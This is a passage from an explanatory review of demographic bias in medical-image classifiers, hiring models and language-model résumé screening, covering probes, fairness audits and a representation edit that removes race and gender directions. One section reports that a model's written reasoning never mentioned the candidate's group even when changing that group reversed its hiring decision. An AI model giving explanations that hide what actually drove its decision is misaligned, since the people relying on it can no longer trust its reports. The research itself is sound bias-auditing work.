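On average across six models and ten findings, removing sex information lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001, even though a probe could predict sex with an AUC of 0.94. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015, although the probe's AUC for race was 0.83. Removing heart failure, which the models encoded less strongly (probe AUC 0.77), lowered it by 0.018. Age was both strongly encoded and useful, and removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.012.

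The loss depended mainly on how strongly the characteristic was associated with the finding in the patients' records, which explained about half of the variation in the losses. For characteristics with two values, adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6 percentage points. This supports the idea behind the second link, because classifiers benefited from characteristics that helped to predict the label. It also shows why an easily recognised attribute such as sex may hardly matter.

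Removing race did not make the classifiers perform more equally across racial groups. The average gap in AUC between the groups with the highest and lowest values was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. Removing heart failure and a related heart condition as well widened the gap slightly. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how findings appear and how common they are, and partly to random variation where groups are small.

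However, AUC can miss a harmful use of race. If a classifier lowered every Black patient's score for a disease by the same amount, the order of scores within each group would stay the same, and so would each group's AUC, but more Black patients would fall below the cutoff and go undiagnosed. In Kim and colleagues' data, the gaps at a fixed cutoff were larger than the gaps in AUC. For age and race, false alarm rates differed between groups by 14 to 17 percentage points.

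The method also removes only information that a linear formula can find. A small neural network could still recognise sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91) from what remained. With a different removal method, which also covered some nonlinear patterns, sex and race were the least important of five characteristics, but that method also failed to remove some demographic information.

### A measurable effect of age

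Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, studied decisions made at a cutoff. They removed linear information about sex, race and age together from the representations of CheXpert images, then trained small neural networks to detect disease. They compared how often patients with disease received a "no finding" result, without altering the relation between group and disease.

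With BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the false "no finding" rate for patients under 40 was originally 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group. After the removal, the difference was 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays, the difference fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap probably arises because young patients are usually healthier, so a classifier that can detect that a patient is young needs stronger evidence before it reports disease.

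The change did not help everyone. With BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. Removing the age information also lowered the AUC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. This is consistent with age having made the classifiers more accurate on average while leading them to miss disease in young patients.

The results for race were inconclusive. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no change. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points. Each estimate comes from only three training runs.

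Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and another heart condition, and found that the gaps between age groups did not narrow overall. This may not conflict with Askari and Golnari's findings on age, because Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, while Askari and Golnari compared decisions at a cutoff. If a classifier gives all young patients lower scores for disease, removing age can change many decisions without changing how well the classifier ranks patients of the same age.

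Neither study tests the third link. The foundation models in these experiments already encoded age before anyone trained a classifier to detect disease, and that training did not change the models. The results show that a classifier will use group information it is given, but not that learning to detect disease led a network to encode the group. Askari and Golnari removed three attributes at once, so they cannot attribute the whole effect to age.

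### Building bias into brain scans

Other researchers deliberately create a link between group and disease to test whether networks use it. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) did this with brain MRI scans in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*. They first showed that networks could identify sex and race from scans in three datasets. They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease.

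In their biased training sets, one sex was more common among the people with Alzheimer's and the other among the healthy people. The test sets had the opposite pattern, so a network that had learned to treat sex as evidence of Alzheimer's would make more mistakes. For comparison, they also trained networks on data where the sex proportions were similar in training and testing. The networks trained on the biased data performed significantly worse, especially on people with Alzheimer's.

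A network could also perform badly on women with Alzheimer's because its training set included few of them, even if it never used sex. Achara and colleagues therefore ranked brain regions by their influence on each of three networks: one trained on biased data, one trained on the comparison data, and one trained to recognise the attribute, in this case sex. If the biased network relied on sex, the regions that influenced it more than they influenced the comparison network should be the ones that mattered more for recognising sex.

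For sex, the correlations between these two sets of differences ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, depending on the network and dataset. These figures overstate the relationship because the researchers calculated both sets by subtracting the comparison network's rankings, which would produce a correlation of about 0.5 even if all three rankings were unrelated. When Achara and colleagues ran a further test to account for this, only two of the four results for sex remained significant.

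The evidence for race was weaker. Performance dropped less, and the correlations were 0.32 for one type of network and 0.08 for the other. The researchers had too few Black patients to create an imbalance as strong as the one for sex. They acknowledge that one network may have failed on Black patients with Alzheimer's because it had so few examples.

### Locating the shortcut in the image

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a general version of this comparison, called OSCAR. It again uses three networks, one under test, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise the attribute. The researchers divide each image into regions, using a grid, visible edges or an anatomical map. They rank the regions by their influence on each network's output and combine the rankings over all the test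 images. One resulting measure is a partial correlation, which shows how closely two networks' rankings agree after allowing for what both share with the third.

OSCAR was tested on networks trained to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, pleural effusion in X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the attribute in each case. Its measures were consistent over repeated training runs and varied with how strongly sex and the label were correlated in the training data. They could also distinguish a shortcut confined to a small area from one spread over the image.

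Similar rankings are only indirect evidence that the network uses group information, because signs of disease and signs of sex may lie in the same part of an image. The researchers found stronger evidence by reducing the influence of the suspected regions when the network made its predictions, which narrowed the gap for the group with the worst results. Training the balanced network requires enough data from every combination of group and disease, and this is hard to get for a small group such as the Black patients in the brain scan study.

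Synthetic images avoid this shortage and let researchers control what differs between groups. *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) describes an experiment with artificial brain scans that contained a known disease effect and known biases. Some biases changed the shape of the brain and others the brightness of the image. The researchers measured how strongly each layer of a network encoded the disease and the biases. They found the biases throughout the network, but the network did not necessarily use a bias as a shortcut when it encoded that bias more strongly. When several biases were present, brightness biases influenced the shortcut more than shape biases did. A change in brightness may be easier for a network to detect, as inverted colours were in Hall and colleagues' experiments.

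## Recruitment models trained on biased records

Employers rarely publish their recruitment models or the records used to train them. The best evidence on hiring therefore comes from invented applicant records with a known bias, much like the artificial brain scans. The most famous case is real, but it provides less evidence about how discrimination arises.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources who knew about it. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

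By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges and to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to skills most applicants shared.

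Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

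Dastin does not say whether the models were neural networks. A simple formula with one weight for each term could also penalise "women's" without representing the applicant's sex. It would lower the scores of women who used the word, but not those of other women.

He also does not say what outcome the models learned to predict. He attributes the bias to most of the résumés coming from men, but the earlier example of 900 men and 100 women shows that this is not enough to cause it. A model trained to distinguish successful applicants from rejected ones would systematically mark down "women's" only if recruiters had hired women at a lower rate than men. A model that scored résumés by their similarity to those of past employees would also tend to mark down the word, because it would be rare in them. Chance may have contributed too, because with 50,000 terms and 500 models, some terms would get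 large weights by accident, like the faint clues in Leino and colleagues' simulations.

The tool illustrates the claim well because it lowered the scores of résumés that showed the applicant was a woman. To establish the claim, we would need to know whether information about sex made the models more accurate, and how the same models would have scored résumés if they had been trained on fair records.

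### The same applicants with fair and biased scores

Peña, Serna and colleagues made that comparison possible in *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020) with an experiment called FairCVtest. They invented 24,000 applicants and gave each one a level of education, work experience, availability and language skills, along with a photograph of a real person's face. Some applicants also had a letter of recommendation.

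Every applicant received a fair score, which was a weighted sum of their qualifications plus a little random noise. A recruitment expert advised on the weights. The researchers then made a second set of scores by penalizing the women. Men and women were equally qualified, so the whole difference between their scores in the second set was due to discrimination.

The researchers trained small neural networks on 19,200 of the profiles, each to predict one of the two sets of scores. Each network then scored the remaining 4,800 applicants, and the researchers counted how many of its top 100 were men.

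| Scores used in training | Information about sex | Men in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Stated | 51 |
| Biased | Stated | 87 |
| Biased | None | 50 |
| Biased | Photograph | 77 |
| Biased | Photograph, with sex information removed | 50 |

The network in the third row was trained on biased scores, but its input did not show which applicants were women, so it could not apply the penalty to women alone. Its shortlist was balanced, but its predictions of the biased scores were the least accurate of the first four networks. The network given photographs predicted those scores better, and the one given each applicant's sex did better still. These differences are direct evidence for the second link, that information about the group lowers average error.

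The fourth network received no label for applicants' sex. It received each photograph as 20 numbers from another network, trained to recognise individual faces, and those numbers still contained enough information about sex for the hiring network to apply most of the penalty to women. The results for ethnicity were similar. With scores biased by ethnicity, one of three equally large groups took 90 of the top 100 places when the network received each applicant's ethnicity, and 53 when it received only photographs.

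### Biased scores strengthen the encoding

In *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) extended the 2020 experiment and examined what the hiring networks encoded, which the original had not done. They gave each applicant a short biography from the collection assembled by De-Arteaga and colleagues, and trained networks on the biographies, photographs and qualifications together. They then trained probes to predict gender from the first layer that combined all three. The table gives the results for the most accurate type of probe.

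| Training | Men in the top 1,000 | Accuracy of the probe for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 51.9% | 65.0% |
| Biased scores | 72.9% | 89.5% |
| Biased scores, gender removed from biographies and photographs | 52.8% | 54.1% |

The first two rows use the same applicants and network design, and differ only in the scores. When gender helped to predict the scores, the network encoded it much more strongly. This is a cleaner test of the third link than the experiment on age in chest X-rays, where researchers had to change the mix of patients to change how well age predicted disease.

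The network trained on fair scores also kept some information about gender from the biographies and photographs, enough to predict gender somewhat better than chance (50%). But it did not use this information to favour either sex, and its shortlist was nearly balanced.

### A shortlist from a language model

In *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), Peña, Fierrez and colleagues repeated the comparison without photographs. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to turn each biography into a list of 768 numbers. A small network then combined these numbers with the applicant's qualifications to predict the score. Gender was not among the qualifications, so the network could learn it only from the biography.

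The researchers trained the small network on fair or biased scores, then took the 500 applicants it rated highest. They compared this shortlist with the 500 applicants who had the highest fair scores, half of whom were women. Recall is the share of this second group that made the shortlist, so equal recall for men and women would satisfy equal opportunity. The table shows the results with BERT, including two attempts to remove the bias.

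| Training | Men on the shortlist | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 48.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 69.4% | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words masked | 50.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 54.2% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

Trained on biased scores, the network shortlisted 347 men and 153 women. It left out 113 of the 250 women who deserved a place, compared with 51 when it was trained on fair scores. By the fair scores, 90% of the women on the biased shortlist belonged there, but only 63% of the men did. RoBERTa gave similar results. Training it on biased scores instead of fair ones raised the share of men on the shortlist from 47.8% to 67.0% and lowered the share of deserving women who were shortlisted from 77.2% to 56.0%.

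The employer loses too, because the biased network found fewer of the best applicants overall. An employer with only the biased records could not see this, because a network that uses gender looks more accurate when measured against those records, as in the 2020 experiment.

Peña and colleagues also plotted the 300 numbers that the small network's first layer computed for each applicant. After training on fair scores, applicants clustered by professional sector, such as education or healthcare. After training on biased scores, those clusters broke up and most applicants fell into two regions, one for each gender. The plots reduce 300 numbers to two, so they give only a rough picture, but they are consistent with the results of the 2023 probes.

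### What the two remedies changed

The researchers used integrated gradients to find the words that revealed gender. This technique starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real biography, and adds up how much each word contributes to the change in the score. They listed the most influential words for men and women in each sector. Besides names and pronouns, the women's lists included "family" in healthcare and law, and "husband", "children", "psychology" and "health" in education. The men's list in education included "technology", "engineering" and "economics".

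They replaced such words and the applicants' names with a blank marker, then retrained the network on the same biased scores. The shortlist became almost exactly balanced. Recall mostly recovered but stayed slightly below that of the network trained on fair scores, possibly because words such as "engineering" also give information about a person's profession, which was part of the fair score.

The other remedy, adversarial training, trained the network's first layer to encode less information about gender, much as Brown and colleagues' reversed gradient did for age. Women's recall returned to 79.6%. In the plot, applicants clustered by sector again, with men and women still distinguishable within each cluster. The network had kept information about gender but used it much less. The shortlist still favoured men slightly, but its ratio of women to men, 0.845, passed the four-fifths rule.

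Overall recall was higher after adversarial training than after training on fair scores. This is surprising, since the biased scores contain no extra information about who is qualified. Peña and colleagues suggest that the network relied more on the other features once it had less information about gender. That would explain why recall was higher than in the biased network, but it's less clear why it was also higher than after training on fair scores. They give a single figure for each setup, so chance variation between training runs could explain part of the difference.

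### More language models, less explicit wording

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine language models, including two recent ones from OpenAI, on the same invented applicants. They trained all their hiring networks on biased scores, giving some the original biographies and others versions without names, pronouns and titles.

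A separate classifier predicted gender from the original biographies and the qualifications with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. Without the explicit words, it was still 75% to 80% accurate. The table shows the range across the nine models for each hiring network's 100 highest-ranked applicants.

| Biographies and training | Split between the sexes | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–19 to 75–25 | 90–98% | 35–47% |
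| Original, adversarial training | 74–26 to 59–41 | 86–96% | 49–69% |
| Explicit words removed | 60–40 to 52–48 | 78–86% | 61–71% |
| Explicit words removed, adversarial training | 61–39 to 53–47 | 84–92% | 63–75% |

Removing the explicit words helped more than adversarial training did, and adding adversarial training afterwards did not make the results consistently fairer. The first row probably shows less bias than ordinary training would produce, because the researchers chose each network's settings partly to make men's and women's scores similar.

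Even without the explicit words, every model had lower recall for women than for men. Subtler clues may be responsible, but so may chance, because only about 50 men and 50 women deserved places, and one person changes a group's recall by two percentage points. All nine models also ranked the same applicants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A network trained on fair scores would have been a useful comparison.

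How well a classifier could predict gender was a poor guide to how much the hiring network would discriminate. After explicit gender words were removed, gender was easiest to predict with OpenAI's larger model, at 80%, yet that model had the highest recall for women.

### Limits of invented applicants

All four links in the explanation hold in these experiments. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens or how large the effect is in real recruitment. The researchers chose the size of the penalty, and a smaller one would have made the shortlists less male.

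The invented bias is also unusually easy to learn because it applies to all women and is unrelated to their qualifications. Real managers differ from one another, and might undervalue women only in certain jobs or only after a career break. In real records, gender may also be correlated with experience or specialisation, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference in scores is unfair.

The language models stayed frozen, like the foundation models for X-rays, so the information about gender in their output did not come from training on the hiring scores. The small network learned to keep and use this information. The experiments can't show whether training a whole language model on hiring records would make it encode gender more strongly.

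Finally, every invented applicant is either a man or a woman, so the results say nothing about people who are neither.

### Gender in real biographies

Classifiers also use gender when nobody has deliberately added a penalty to the training data. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict occupations from biographies. The classifiers learned from people's stated occupations, so there was no unfair score to reproduce. Gender still helped them predict because men and women often do different jobs. One classifier used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Swapping words such as "he" and "she" changed its predicted occupation in 12.2% of biographies, more than twice the rate for either of the two classifiers described earlier.

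Some of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the simplest classifier labelled correctly only once their biographies used male words, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. It also labelled some male paralegals as attorneys until their biographies used female words.

The researchers then trained classifiers on biographies without names or gendered pronouns. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the gaps between how often the classifiers correctly identified men's and women's occupations narrowed. For the neural network, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage over men in being correctly classified fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Another neural network could still predict gender from the remaining text with 68.2% accuracy, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

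Once names and pronouns were removed, the occupation network appeared to use other words as substitutes, giving more weight to "women" in every occupation. It also gave a lot of weight to "she" when tested on biographies that still contained the word, even though "she" had not appeared in its training data. The researchers attribute this to the word embeddings, which carry information about words missing from the training biographies. An employer who removes pronouns from its past records but not from new applications could therefore bring the problem back.

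Small differences in recognition can build up if the people one classifier selects become the next one's candidates. In the earlier example, women were 14.6% of surgeons but 11.6% of those whom the simplest classifier recognised. If the recognition rates for men and women did not change between rounds, women's share would fall to 9.2% after a second round and 7.2% after a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated a version in which the gap in recognition widened as women became rarer.

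### Video interviews

The experiments described so far involve biased scores or occupations with unequal numbers of men and women. A set of 10,000 15-second YouTube clips shows what can happen when a group is rare in the data. Crowd workers judged whether they would invite each speaker to a job interview, and entrants in a competition built programs to predict these scores. Researchers later rebuilt two of the winning programs and compared their predictions with the workers' scores.

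Most of the speakers were white. The workers scored Asian speakers higher on average than white speakers, but both programs scored them lower. A program that had learned to recognise Asian speakers and copy the workers' preferences would have favoured them, so the result looks more like a failure to learn about a small group than the use of group information. It could also be chance, because there were few Asian speakers and nobody tested whether the error changed with their number.

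There were roughly equal numbers of men and women, and the workers slightly favoured women. The programs widened that difference. Men had passed the four-fifths threshold under the workers' scores, but several times fell below it under the programs' predictions. This may be partly because the predictions varied less than the workers' scores. Less variation can widen the gap in selection rates even if the gap in average scores stays the same. For example, if women average 0.52, men average 0.48 and the cutoff is 0.50, then with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 55% of women and 45% of men pass, a ratio of 0.81. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the rates are 58% and 42%, a ratio of 0.73.

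*Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) describes a model for automated video interviews that also favoured women. The researchers left gender out of its input but kept features of the voice, such as pitch, that often reveal it. The model's predictions would have selected 11% of women and 8% of men. The model may have used pitch to tell women from men, but the gap could also come from differences in how well they did in the interviews.

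Changing the mix of training examples may not help much. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) found that including high-performing minority applicants more often in training reduced adverse impact only slightly and made the model less accurate.

### A recruitment model in daily use

Evidence from working systems is rarer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines a model at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the model compares the advertisement with the CVs in a database and recommends 100 people to a recruiter. It learned from how candidates had responded when recruiters contacted them. The study covered 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

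Women with CVs in the database were 0.64 times as likely as men to appear among the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from a period when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs, which Jobindex has hidden since 2021. They did not test this explanation, or whether the model could distinguish men from women. Their measure compares women with men across the whole database, without adjusting for profession or qualifications. If more of the vacancies were in male-dominated fields, the model would recommend fewer women even if it did not use gender.

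The mix of vacancies cannot explain everything, though. On the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 for the model's top choices and 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted, including some they had found through their own searches. The model therefore favoured men more than the recruiters did for the same jobs. It may have used gender, or given more weight to kinds of experience more common among men. To find out, researchers would have to change the signs of gender in the CVs and see whether the recommendations changed.

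## Language models and deployed systems in hiring

In FairCVtest, small networks trained on deliberately biased scores learned to favour men. But an employer can also screen applicants without training a network, by pasting a job advertisement and a CV into a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, and asking whether to interview the applicant. The language model was not trained on the employer's records, so any preference it has for one group must come from somewhere else.

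### Group features learned from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This training also minimizes average error, and it rewards features that identify groups. Suppose a sentence about someone called Maria continues with either "he" or "she". A model that cannot use the name gives each word a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If "she" comes next, a model that gave it 95% has a loss of 0.05. Maria's sex also helps predict her job, because texts describe more women than men as nurses.

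The second link in the explanation therefore holds in a different form. Information about a person's social group reduces a language model's error in predicting text, so the model would learn to recognise sex even if no employer had ever discriminated.

Developers then train the model further, using sample answers and people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. This later training can change how the model uses group information without removing that information. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black men slightly lower than white men. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), they suggest that both stages of training contribute. Text from the internet may over-represent certain social views, and developers who tried to correct one bias may have introduced another.

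Language models can also form new stereotypes while in use. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago in which models made simulated hiring decisions. The models came to sort candidates into different kinds of jobs by ethnic group, with worse results than human participants. The researchers had invented the ethnic groups, so the models could not have learned these stereotypes from their training text.

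### Realistic details bring out a bias

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same CV twice and changing only the name. If the decisions differ consistently between groups, the model is using something the name conveys. In early tests of this kind, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked with more realistic prompts. They took 111 real information technology résumés and varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They included one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt and averaged the results over all four.

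With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Whenever the details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

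The bias was about as large when Karvonen and Marks edited Meta's description to remove a passage about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced a bias in the same direction.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the racial gap seen with Meta's details disappeared. It returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to candidates in the top 10%.

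High acceptance rates in the simple tests may be part of the reason. With simple prompts, the four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap between groups. With realistic prompts, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%. Many more candidates were close to the cutoff, where a slight preference can change the decision. The simple tests may therefore have missed a preference that the models already had.

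### Clues without names, and explanations without race

Removing names does not prevent racial discrimination. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

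A college also suggests prestige and region, so this result alone does not prove that the models responded to race. The researchers tried to limit the problem by choosing colleges of similar standing in the same two cities.

In settings where the models' decisions were biased, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the written explanations, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review them. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason step by step, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the candidate's apparent group reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not mention group in any of these cases.

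In one example, Claude evaluated the same military technician's résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It accepted Williams, writing that the skills from government work were transferable, but rejected Baker, citing the lack of experience at a modern technology company. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

### Editing the race and gender directions

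Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' representations directly. Unlike a probe, this can test whether a model uses group information, because it removes differences along the directions that correspond to race and gender. The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that describe people from two groups, such as Black and white people. At each layer, average the representations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
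2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot do not dominate, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint:

   b = ½ × (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

4. When the model reads a real résumé, move each representation v to that midpoint:

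   v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The edit makes this correction for race and gender together, at every layer and every word or word fragment.

Suppose a representation contains only two numbers with equal standard deviations. The average is (3, 5) for white people and (1, 5) for Black people, so the direction between the averages is (1, 0) and the midpoint along it is 2. A white candidate at (2.8, 4.1) and a Black candidate at (1.3, 4.1) both move to (2, 4.1), so the model can no longer distinguish them. The second number, which might reflect their experience, is unchanged.

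Setting the first number to zero would also make the candidates identical, but it would put both outside the model's normal range. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, some models stopped giving valid answers.

The edit requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the test covered only the four downloadable models. The edit typically reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5.

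This is good evidence that the models had been using information along those directions. The researchers had calculated the directions from invented scenarios, not from the résumés, so they had not fitted the edit to the gaps they wanted to remove. The edit also reduced the bias from college names, even though the scenarios signalled race in other ways. This supports the view that the models had inferred race from the colleges.

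The edit did little damage to the models' general abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. With simple prompts, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

With realistic prompts, however, the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot explain all of this increase. If the edit had raised white candidates to the Black candidates' rate and men to the women's, and both gaps had been 12 points, overall acceptance would have risen by about 12 points, not 13.5. The edit probably also changed how the model judged candidates in general. An edit of the same size along an unrelated direction would be a useful comparison.

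The experiment used only models that were already trained, so it does not test why they encoded race and gender. It also covers only one field of work, two races and two genders, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Audits that disagree

Other researchers have tested language models in hiring and found biases in different directions. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan at the University of Washington studied retrieval models, which turn the job description and each résumé into a list of numbers, then rank the résumés by how similar their numbers are to the job description's. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), the data include 39,814 pairings of a job description with a set of 80 equally qualified candidates, each scored by three models.

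Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models for a yes-or-no decision on one candidate at a time, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

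*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, examined both the writing and the screening of résumés. Its researchers, from Bocconi University, had registered the project in the AEA RCT Registry in 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the main experiment generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations.

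| Audit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three retrieval models rank résumés | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests, women's names in 11.1% |
| An and colleagues | Five models score a résumé out of 100 | All favour women; most score Black men below white men |
| Rozado | 22 models choose between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models answer yes or no | GPT-3.5 favours white people and men; later models mostly favour Black people and women, or neither |
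| *Automating inequality?* | Six models, generated résumés | Almost no average gap between men and women, but gaps within occupations |

The gender bias researchers measure in a language model can depend on how they prompt it. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women when it scored résumés out of 100, but Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.9 percentage points when it gave yes-or-no answers about entry-level jobs. An employer can't tell from either result what the model would do with a different prompt.

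Rozado compared two formats using the same CVs. When the models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible. When they had to choose between candidates, every model favoured women. A tiny difference could decide the outcome of such a choice, as in the earlier example of limited places. Adding a line that stated each candidate's sex increased women's share of the choices from 56.9% to 58.9%. Replacing the names with neutral labels, and balancing which sex received which label, removed this preference.

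The order of the CVs had a larger effect than sex. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Rozado's design kept this from affecting the comparison between men and women, but an employer who listed candidates alphabetically could give people whose names come early in the alphabet a larger advantage than the models gave women.

### Averages that conceal differences

An audit can also miss a bias by averaging over groups. In An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men, but Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women. Averaging the two differences equally gives a racial gap of only 0.07 points. Gao and colleagues' main measure of racial bias combines men and women this way, so it could understate a penalty that applies only to Black men.

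*Automating inequality?* found that averaging across occupations could also hide a bias. The management researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models penalised whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. The penalties almost cancelled out overall. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers were women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower.

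Rozado found a weaker version of the same pattern. The models chose women more often in occupations with more women (correlation 0.48), but on average they favoured women in all 70 occupations. The result for carpenters was not statistically significant. Both sets of results could come from a stereotype about who does each job, combined with a general preference for women that is stronger in some tests than in others. This is only a possible explanation. An and colleagues found that the preference for women persisted in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

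Instructions did not reliably correct the gender gap in scores. Asking the models in *Automating inequality?* to be neutral had little effect, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations.

### Have newer models reversed the bias?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5, released in 2023, accepted white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates. It made the same decision for both candidates in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it accepted only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. Kline, Rose and Walters found a similar gap of 1.6 points when they sent invented applications to large US companies.

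None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Most of the later models also favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models towards favouring minorities, then towards neutrality as the methods improved. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it, and their sample includes only one model from 2023. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same résumés to a model before and after its later training.

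Newer models do not always favour women. According to eWeek, a study that tested mid-sized downloadable models on 332,044 real job advertisements from India found that most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men in most of the five models they tested, four of which were newer than GPT-3.5.

The groups that rank highest also depend on the retrieval model. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined which group appeared most often among the top 10% of résumés for each job. With one model from the company Cohere, white women appeared most often for 48% of jobs and Black men for 4%. With a model from Mistral, white men appeared most often for 73% of jobs and white women for 5%.

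Seshadri and colleagues also found that the rankings were fragile. When they changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, an average of 46% of the résumés in the top five dropped out. But adding a few typos or changing the line breaks could sometimes disturb the rankings as much. So if a résumé falls in the ranking after a name change, that is weak evidence that the model used race. The evidence would be stronger if name changes consistently helped one group and harmed another.

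### Bias in the résumés themselves

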